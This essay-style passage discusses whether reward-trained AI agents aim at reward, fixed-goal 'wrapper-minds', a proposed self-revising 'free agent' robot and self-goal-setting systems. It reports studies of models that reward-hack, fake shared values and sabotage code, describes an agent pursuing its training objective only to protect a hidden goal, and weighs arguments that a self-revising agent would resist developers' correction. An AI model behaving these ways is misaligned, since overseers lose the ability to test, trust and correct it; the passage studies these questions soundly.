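In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained language models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions, to see what else the models would learn. The models then cheated in new settings. They also preferred graders who knew less and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave them high rewards. This is closer to caring about the grader than anything METR saw. But the models learned by imitating examples rather than from reward, so although the study shows that a language model can easily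 pick up such a tendency, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic, where it learned to cheat. It also began to do things that had earned it no reward, such as pretending to share its developers' values, cooperating with people who had malicious plans and trying to sabotage code. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't develop these other behaviours.

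This supports Turner's general account quite well. The model earned reward in much the same way in both versions, so if training had simply made reward its aim, it should have turned out much the same in both. How it turned out seems to have depended on whether cheating meant breaking the rules, as in one version, or following instructions, as in the other. But the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the study can't show how often this happens without that teaching.

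### Learned shortcuts

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, gives another reason why people don't behave like maximisers. Direct optimisation means working out the best action afresh each time, which takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans to compare. An agent can reduce the computation needed for each decision by learning, over many attempts, a rule that goes straight from a situation to a good action. Millidge calls this "amortised" optimisation, because the agent does the computation once and benefits from it in later decisions. An experienced cellist uses such a rule to find a familiar note, but may have to plan the fingering of an awkward new passage.

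Millidge thinks people run mostly on such learned approximations and optimise directly only some of the time. He expects the same of AI systems built on neural networks, at least in the near future, because they also have limited computing power. One critic replied that company founders and professional athletes optimise very hard. The critic added that if a chess grandmaster beats you, it makes no difference whether she searched through the moves or recognised the position. Millidge answered that his claim is about how people's minds are built, not how much they can achieve. He also accepts that an agent with unlimited resources might optimise differently.

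Millidge's view explains why an agent might not search for the highest reward, but it doesn't settle what the agent aims at. A learned rule can approximate the behaviour of either a reward maximiser or an agent that loves tidy floors, and in familiar situations the two rules may be the same. Millidge also argues that people come to care about very abstract ideas, such as what humanity would want if it were wiser, although nothing in the brain directly rewards them for it. If he is right, a system with a similar design might do this too, but we would still need to know which abstract ideas it would care about.

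### Arguing from people to machines

People are the most familiar evidence that an agent can learn from reward without aiming at it. The argument is short:

1. People's brains learn from reward.
2. Most people don't aim mainly at reward.
3. Therefore an agent that learns from reward needn't aim mainly at reward.

If both premises are true, people are a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers by definition. But this shows only that agents trained by reward needn't be reward maximisers. To conclude that AI systems won't be, we would also have to show that the causes that keep people from aiming at reward are present when companies train these systems.

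On Campolo's view, the first premise is false. If people aren't reinforcement learners, they aren't examples of what reinforcement learning produces, so we can learn little about AI from their indifference to reward. Christiano accepts that reward plays some part in the brain but thinks many other things do too. He doubts that people learn to fear death, or to have hopes for their children, through reward. If he is right, people are rather weak evidence about a system that gets its goals from reward alone.

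The second premise is disputed too. Seth Herd, whose neuroscience research dealt with dopamine, thinks that people optimise for reward but do it badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of wonderful experiences. Herd suggests that this is partly because, when they decide, the pain of thinking about abandoning their families outweighs all the later pleasure. If so, a better planner would be *more* likely to enter. This is the objection from hidden pleasure again, and the same reply applies, that the person needn't be trying to avoid the painful thought.

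Even if both premises are true, people and AI systems differ in ways that could matter. Language models know about reward before anyone starts rewarding them. Byrnes adds that the human reward system responds to thoughts as well as to outward events. If someone offered you a bubble tea to secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens, you would feel terrible just thinking about it, even though nobody would find out. An AI system rewarded only for its visible behaviour has no such penalty, so each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, training teaches it that breaking rules leads to reward. Byrnes argues that people stay compassionate in such cases partly because their brains update their compassion only when other people are present. Most AI training has no equivalent, so arguments that AI systems will be decent because people are look rather weak.

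### Whether there has to be a fixed goal at all

The discussion so far has been about which goal training produces. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why a capable agent should have one fixed goal at all. Many writers on AI risk picture an artificial general intelligence as a set of powerful abilities inside an outer "wrapper" that uses them all to pursue one unchanging goal. People don't seem to work like that. They can plan and reason about almost anything, yet their goals change over time, and they often welcome this. If people became so much more capable than other apes without a wrapper, a machine might not need one either.

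In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) coined the term "wrapper-mind" for an agent with a fixed goal. According to the finality argument, such an agent will protect its goal, but nostalgebraist replies that this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal. Whether an agent is a wrapper-mind matters in practice, because one that isn't might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, as people are.

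Rob Bensinger answers that changeable goals tend to become stable because agents with stable goals get more done. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has a reason to restrain the other, though they might instead agree on a compromise and stick to it. A more ordinary example is a woman who books cello lessons every Sunday and cancels them every Monday to save money, losing her deposit each time. Both selves would do better to agree on one lesson a fortnight.

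Bensinger's argument explains well why goals that conflict over the same resources might stabilise. It is less convincing for someone whose goals change once, in a direction she is happy with. It also assumes that each version of the agent judges the whole future by what it wants at the time. Byrnes thinks the pressure on an agent to protect its desires is a strong default but not inevitable, because some of those desires may lead it to accept some changes. People who believe they grow wiser with age are an example, though he concedes that they may just be making the best of something they can't prevent.

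Quintin Pope goes further and argues that an agent's existing values can give it reason to adopt new ones. Suppose a person has learned to be kind and not to steal, and now has to choose between charities. Her existing values give her little guidance, so she considers a new one, such as maximising happiness. She looks for cases where it would conflict with her old values, and modifies, limits or rejects it. Pope thinks any system that can learn values will tend to do something like this. The process is close to Richardson's account of how ends adjust to one another. Whether it occurs in AI systems is an empirical question, and Pope's argument doesn't show that people would like the new values.

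Jacob Pfau suggests that a system might have several goals that apply in separate situations, so training never forces them to compete. He still thinks it is coherent to expect a single final goal in much more advanced systems. The commenter TekhneMakre thinks less depends on the question than nostalgebraist supposes, because an agent whose goals keep shifting would still find money, knowledge and power useful for most of them. TekhneMakre adds that any agent that has a large effect on the world must have pushed in a fairly consistent direction while doing so.

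Thane Ruthenis (2022), in *In defense of wrapper-minds*, gives the most direct explanation of where a wrapper would come from. Suppose training rewards an agent for some objective *R* across a very wide range of environments. An agent with any other goal will eventually meet an environment where that goal distracts it from *R*, and it will do worse. Long and varied enough training should therefore produce an agent that pursues only *R*.

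A critic points out that this conflates the structure of an agent with the content of its goal. An agent could have a wrapper and a fixed goal other than *R*, yet pursue *R* during training because it realised that doing so would protect its own goal. It would then score as highly as an agent that wanted *R*, so training would not favour either. The argument also depends on training across a wider range of environments than any real programme covers, much as the convergence theorems depend on an agent trying everything. With a narrower range, training could just as well produce an agent with several goals that had never conflicted, and the first conflict might come only after its release.

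## What an artificial agent would need to set its own goals

When an agent comes out of training with a goal nobody intended, the goal was produced by training, much as rats' attachment to a cue was produced by hunger and repetition, and the agent did not set it. To set its own goals as people seem to, an agent's thinking would have to affect what it pursues. Campolo has designed such an agent, but only on paper, and other researchers have built agents that pick their own goals in a narrower sense.

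### Campolo's free agent

*Free agents* begins with a fairly standard agent design. The agent starts with an evaluation, which gives a number to every state of the world, and it tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the first numbers, which correspond to people's innate likes and dislikes. By acting, the agent learns a world model, which describes the states that exist and the actions that lead from one to another.

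The agent has an unusual set of mental actions, which change the contents of a workspace, something like a notepad, instead of the outside world. It can copy information into the workspace, alter it, compare it with memories and save the result. It learns from experience what each mental action does and which sequences help it. These sequences are its reasoning, and some end by rewriting the evaluation.

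A robot in the corridor of a care home could go to the store room and tidy the shelves, or to the lounge and keep the residents company.

| State | Designer's value | Value after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Store room | 5 | 5 |
| Lounge | 2 | 8 |

At first the agent goes to the store room every morning. One evening it copies its record of the day into the workspace and finds that it spent six hours on the shelves while several residents sat alone. It compares tidiness with company, concludes that company matters more, and changes the number next to the lounge from 2 to 8. The next morning it goes to the lounge. In an ordinary decision process, the agent can't change these numbers, but here it does so through its own mental actions.

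However, the robot may not have a new final goal. If the designer wanted tidy shelves only for the residents' sake, the robot has found a better way to do what the designer wanted. This simple version of the design stores only one number per state, which doesn't show why the state is valuable, so it can't distinguish a corrected belief about how to achieve a final goal from a change in that goal. A fuller version would need separate numbers for how much the robot values states for their own sake.

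Campolo also considers the objection that the robot could work out that company matters more but have no incentive to act on that belief. One reply is to define beliefs about value as beliefs that make the agent update its evaluation. Another is to build in a mechanism that brings behaviour into line with such beliefs, and to pair each belief with a further belief that acting on it is more reasonable than acting against it. The robot would then have no reason to remove the mechanism unless the mechanism clashed badly with the initial evaluation. The second reply is better because it specifies what the designer would have to build. It does leave one rule fixed, "do what you judge worthwhile", but that rule doesn't specify what is worthwhile.

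### How the agent learned to reason

The weakest point in the design is that the agent learned its mental actions while serving the designer's evaluation. Write *f*₀ for that evaluation, *G* for the world model and *r* for the agent's habits of reasoning. If *T* is the reasoning that revises the evaluation and *L* is the learning that produced those habits, then

$$f_1 = T(f_0, G, r), \qquad r = L(f_0, \text{experience})$$

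The robot starts with the numbers its designer chose and revises them, but those numbers also determined which ways of thinking it found worth learning.

This problem isn't necessarily insurmountable, because a skill can be used for purposes other than the one it was learned for. People may have learned to count in order to keep track of sheep, and mathematicians now use counting to study prime numbers. The harder problem is that the robot keeps learning after it has rewritten its evaluation, and the toy model doesn't specify what determines which mental actions it will repeat.

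If the designer's numbers still determine what the robot learns, a day in the lounge earns 2 instead of 5. Learning will then weaken the reasoning that sent the robot there, and it will probably drift back to the shelves, so its objective stays fixed. If the new numbers determine what the robot learns, a day in the lounge earns 8, but it would have earned 8,000 if the robot had written that. The robot will therefore learn to write enormous numbers next to whatever is closest.

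A designer could avoid both problems by training the robot's reasoning on tasks with checkable answers, such as puzzles and predictions, before letting the robot apply it to values. Schooling does something similar for children. But evidence can correct "the residents use these shelves every day" much more easily than "company matters more than tidiness". To revise the second, the robot would mostly have to look for conflicts among its values, as in Richardson's method, and which values survive may depend heavily on where it started. An experimenter could test how much the starting point matters by giving several robots different first evaluations and the same experience, then checking whether they end up agreeing. The experience would have to be rich because, as Campolo points out, an agent in a very simple environment might never learn to reason.

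A commenter on *Free agents* raises a different problem, that the graph and its numbers have no way to express doubt. The commenter would have the agent keep several possible world models and evaluations, with a probability for each. If the robot gives probability *p* to the lounge being worth 8 and 1 − *p* to its being worth 2, its expected value is

$$8p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 6p$$

This exceeds the store room's 5 when *p* is greater than one half. The robot could then change its mind gradually, look for evidence and stay cautious in the meantime. But the starting probabilities and the rule for updating them would stay fixed, so the robot would be choosing its values according to something close to a meta-level objective.

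### Six faculties

Campolo's design and the evidence about people suggest that an agent needs at least six faculties to set its goals by thinking about them. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that goal-setting requires each one.

| Faculty | What goes wrong without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract representation | The robot can aim for a tidy shelf but not for fairness | Moderate |
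| Imagining futures | It can't compare ways of living it has never tried | Mixed |
| A model of itself as able to act otherwise | It never asks whether its goal is a good one | Weak |
| Values that reasoning can change | It decides that company matters more and goes on tidying | Strong, but almost by definition |
| Control that holds a goal against distraction | It sets off for the lounge and stops at the first untidy shelf | Good |
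| Learning that makes the change last | It has to reach the same conclusion again every morning | Good |

Lhermitte's patients, who used whatever objects he put in front of them, are the best evidence that an agent needs control to set its own goals. Artificial agents also have trouble with control. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) survey research on "goal drift", in which an agent gradually departs from its objective over a long series of interactions, in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*. They conclude that an agent can follow instructions well and still fail to keep to a goal for long.

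The need for lasting change is almost as clear. When a user persuades a chatbot of something, the conversation normally leaves the model's parameters as they were, so the change doesn't carry over to the next user. Further training could make it permanent, but Akinrele and colleagues report that learning new tasks can damage old abilities, and that editing one fact can leave related beliefs inconsistent. They also consider it a gap that most systems store their memories externally, but this seems less serious for goals. A robot could keep a new goal, such as spending more time in the lounge, well enough by reading a note about it every morning, as a forgetful person does with a diary.

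The evidence is mixed on whether an agent must be able to imagine its future to set its own goals. *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel* (Kwan et al., 2012) describes K.C., a man whose amnesia had left him unable to imagine his own future experiences. He still weighed later rewards against earlier ones much as other people do. Perhaps an agent only needs to *represent* a future, for instance in words or numbers, without imagining the experience of it. But K.C. was choosing between sums of money, which is easier than deciding whether to become a cellist, and he had grown up with an ordinary imagination.

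The main argument for a self-model is Campolo's suggestion that people start to question their goals once they realise they could act differently. This is plausible, but the model needn't be very accurate, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made. Without a self-model, an agent could still change its goals, as the rats did, but it probably couldn't ask whether to change them.

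The fourth faculty, reasoning that can affect an agent's values, is less an empirical discovery than part of what it means to set goals by reasoning. Whether present systems have it, however, is an empirical question. Akinrele and colleagues cite a benchmark called Belief-R, on which many language models struggled to revise their conclusions when they received new information. The models that revised readily also tended to abandon conclusions they should have kept. The benchmark tested conclusions about facts rather than values, and newer models may do better.

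Campolo suggests a test that concerns values more directly. The experimenter asks a language model to give sentences a moral score, gets it to reason about ethics, and then asks it to score the sentences again. A change in the scores wouldn't be enough, because the model might be responding to the experimenter's wording. The experimenter could check this by giving some models a good argument and others a bad one worded just as confidently. If the scores changed equally in both groups, the argument's quality would not explain the change.

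Heylighen would add a seventh requirement, that something is at stake for the agent. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and he thinks the distinction between good and bad comes from this. A language model produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so on his view it has no goals of its own. This reasonably explains how animals got their first values, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to get them, since the care-home robot got its first values from a designer. Heylighen also accepts that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, which would give them something to reason from.

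### Agents that generate their own goals

Some working systems do generate goals, without the kind of reasoning Campolo has in mind. Researchers call them autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent has three parts:

1. A goal generator proposes a goal *g*, such as reaching a certain spot.
2. A goal-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), picks actions that depend on the goal as well as the state. One policy serves every goal, so practice at reaching the window also helps with the shelf beside it.
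3. The agent rewards itself when it reaches *g*, usually with a 1, and learns from that reward.

Cédric Colas and colleagues reviewed this research in 2022, when it mostly concerned simulated robots and games. Researchers had already tried many kinds of goal generator, including ones that favour novelty or learning progress. Much of the later work has aimed to improve how the generator chooses goals.

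Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, argue that a goal is useful for exploration only if it is both new to the agent and within reach. Imagine an agent that starts each episode in one of two sealed rooms, and usually in the first. If it seeks only novelty, it will keep trying to reach the second room through the wall. If it seeks only what it can reach, it will stay where it is. Yang and colleagues multiply the two considerations:

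$$g^* = \arg\max_g \; V(s,g) \times \frac{1}{n_g}$$

Here *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of times the agent has visited *g*, and *V*(*s*, *g*) measures how quickly and reliably it can get there. If *g* is *k* steps away and the agent never slips, *V* is γ^*k*. With γ at 0.9 and invented visits, the scores are:

| Place | Steps away | *V* | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near corner | 2 | 0.81 | 40 | 0.020 |
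| Far corner | 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.087 |
| Other room | Out of reach | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the far corner. After 20 visits, the score falls to 0.017 and the near corner becomes more attractive, if nothing else has changed.

The agent also needs a rule for when to give up. If it chose a goal once and kept it for the whole episode, a bad estimate could send it after something it can't reach. If it chose again at every step, it would wander almost at random while its estimates were still changing. Yang and colleagues have the agent drop a goal when *V* falls below its level when the agent chose that goal. An agent that set off for the far corner at 0.35 and slipped into a spot where *V* is 0.30 would choose again. Unlike the players who spent too long filling a net with octopus, it gives up when its goal is receding, but it won't switch just because something better has turned up.

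In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SUN explored better than the methods they compared it with. They made some of the test environments themselves, with traps and unreachable places that suit a method designed to avoid them, but SUN also did well on standard tasks.

Language models can propose goals that nobody has reached before, whereas SUN picks from places the agent remembers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a single language model both to invent programming puzzles and to solve them. It might write a short program and an input and then have to predict the output, or see the output and have to work out the input. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. The model earned a reward for each correct solution and another for proposing a suitable puzzle. If *q* is the share of its attempts at a puzzle that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

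$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - q & \text{if } 0 < q < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } q = 0 \text{ or } q = 1 \end{cases}$$

Out of eight attempts at a puzzle it has set itself, the model gets a reward of 0.875 for setting it if it solves it once, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and nothing if it always or never solves it. The model therefore keeps setting itself harder problems as it improves, without people supplying any.

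Each of these systems has an objective that its designers fixed in advance. The table also includes two earlier systems that Yang and colleagues compare with SUN. Both keep several estimates of how reachable each goal is and treat disagreement among the estimates as a sign that the agent has something to learn.

| System | Goals it favours | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (2026) | Reachable places it has seldom visited | The formula, and how close two places must be to count as one |
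| DISCOVER (2025) | Goals with a high average estimate and a lot of disagreement | The formula, and the weight on disagreement |
| AdaGoal (2022) | Goals with the most disagreement | The formula |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | Puzzles it solves sometimes but not often | The reward for proposing, the kinds of puzzle, and the checker |

Akinrele and colleagues describe present AI systems as having no intrinsic drives. That seems too sweeping, because a preference for rarely visited places is a kind of drive and needs no prompting. Their claim that goal generation stays tied to particular domains is better supported. SUN would send the care-home robot to the boiler room because it had rarely been there. *Absolute Zero* depends on a checker, and no program can check whether the residents feel less lonely. Neither system can evaluate whether novelty or difficulty is worth pursuing, which Campolo wants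 his agent to be able to do.

### What language models do without a task

Another way to look for self-chosen goals is to give a capable agent no task. Stefan Szeider tried this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). His language-model agents reasoned and acted in a continuous loop, gave themselves feedback, and kept a memory between cycles. Across 18 runs with six models, the agents showed three patterns. Some took on projects and worked on them over many cycles, some methodically investigated their own thinking, and some developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

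So language models don't stop when nobody gives them a task, and they can keep a project going for some time. This counts against a strict version of Heylighen's claim that their goals come from prompts, but it is weaker evidence that they *chose* the projects. If a model takes up the same kind of activity every time, its training has probably given it a tendency to do so, which is closer to an innate drive than to a conclusion about what is worthwhile. The set-up may also have contributed, because a language model needs some text to start from, and one that keeps reading its own comments on its behaviour has an obvious subject to write about. The loop could turn a chance remark in the first cycle into a theme for the rest of the run.

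An experimenter could learn more by intervening. She could erase the agent's memory halfway through its project. If the agent returned to the project, that would suggest the project came from a stable tendency. She could also give the agent good and bad arguments that the project is pointless. If the agent dropped the project for a good argument but not for a bad one, it would have one of the six faculties, values that reasoning can change, at least for small goals.

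Outside such experiments, people usually decide what AI systems work on. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. That statement describes how the company divides the work, but doesn't show how well its models would choose priorities. A model that suggests research questions does part of the goal-setting, because people can only choose among questions that they or a model have thought of.

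### Whether such agents are desirable

The main argument for building free agents is that designers make moral mistakes, and an agent that faithfully follows its designer's values will follow the mistaken ones too. Campolo imagines an artificial agent built 500 years ago. If it obeyed the values of its time, it might have helped with witch-hunts, but with even a little moral understanding of its own, it would have objected. People today very likely have similar blind spots.

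Campolo also thinks obedient systems are easier to misuse. If an AI system behaves well only because it follows an ethical code, someone with enough technical skill can remove or replace the code. A free agent's values would rest on many beliefs that support one another, so changing those values might mean retraining the agent from scratch. A dictator could try to raise a free agent that shared his aims, but he would have to hope that it never changed its mind about them. Dictators generally restrict independent thought, which suggests that they would prefer an obedient machine.

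Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that a fully autonomous machine could not act unethically. They reject older definitions on which an agent is autonomous if its goals come from within, because those describe only independence. In their view, an action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it, and reasons must be coherent to explain anything. Coherence requires the agent to suppose that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. A robot that lies whenever lying is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop working. Since Hooker and Kim regard ethical principles as conditions of coherence, they conclude that unethical behaviour is never autonomous.

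This definition gives designers something to aim for but little protection, because a machine that deceives people for incoherent reasons still deceives them, even if it doesn't count as autonomous. It can also be hard to find the reason that the test should examine. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance with a separate rule for each route and time of day, each allowing it to use its siren for non-emergency patients. Each rule passes the test because it applies too rarely to affect other drivers. But the real reason behind all the rules is to save time, and that reason fails because drivers would start to ignore sirens. Hooker and Kim correctly say that the test must apply to the real reason, but in a large neural network, someone would first have to discover what that reason is.

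The case against free agents starts with safety testing. Developers currently test an AI system before release and rely on it to behave in much the same way afterwards. A system that rewrites its values undermines this. Suppose the care-home robot revises its evaluation every evening, and each revision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful value. A test lasting 100 evenings would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, since 0.999<sup>100</sup> is about 0.90. Over the next 2,000 evenings, about five and a half years, the chance of at least one harmful revision is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86%. The robot might notice some of its mistakes and undo them, but a mistake could also lead to others, because each revision starts from the values the last one left.

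Developers might then be unable to correct the mistake. By the finality argument, the robot would resist having its old numbers restored, because by its present values they would make every day worse by 3. Campolo counts values that are hard to change from outside as protection against dictators, but they would also protect the robot from its developers. He acknowledges that such values could make adjustments by further training less effective, and accepts the trade-off. Whether he is right to accept it depends on whether it is more likely that the wrong people will try to change the agent or that the agent will need changing. For a first attempt at an untested design, it seems more likely that the agent will need changing.

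Doubt could make a free agent easier to correct. Campolo expects that an agent that had learned to reason under uncertainty would also be uncertain about its values. He quotes the AI researcher Peter Eckersley, who thought agents unsure of the right thing to do were more likely to tolerate the agency of others. When *p* is 0.7, the lounge has an expected value of 6.2, so the robot goes there. If the staff object and the robot treats their objection as evidence, *p* might fall to 0.4 and the value to 4.4, and the robot would return to the shelves without being reprogrammed. This works only while the robot gives weight to the staff's opinion. If it concluded that they were prejudiced or confused, their objections would no longer change *p*, and in the witch-hunt case we would want it to respond that way.

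However, a free agent needn't be free to act, and could be as restricted as a chatbot that answers only yes or no. A less restricted one could explain that it thinks the residents need company, and the staff could decide whether to send the robot to the lounge. People could then benefit from moral reasoning that isn't limited by the designer's errors, while a harmful revision would lead to bad advice before bad actions. The staff would still have to tell a good argument from a persuasive bad one, which would be hardest when the agent had seen something they had missed.
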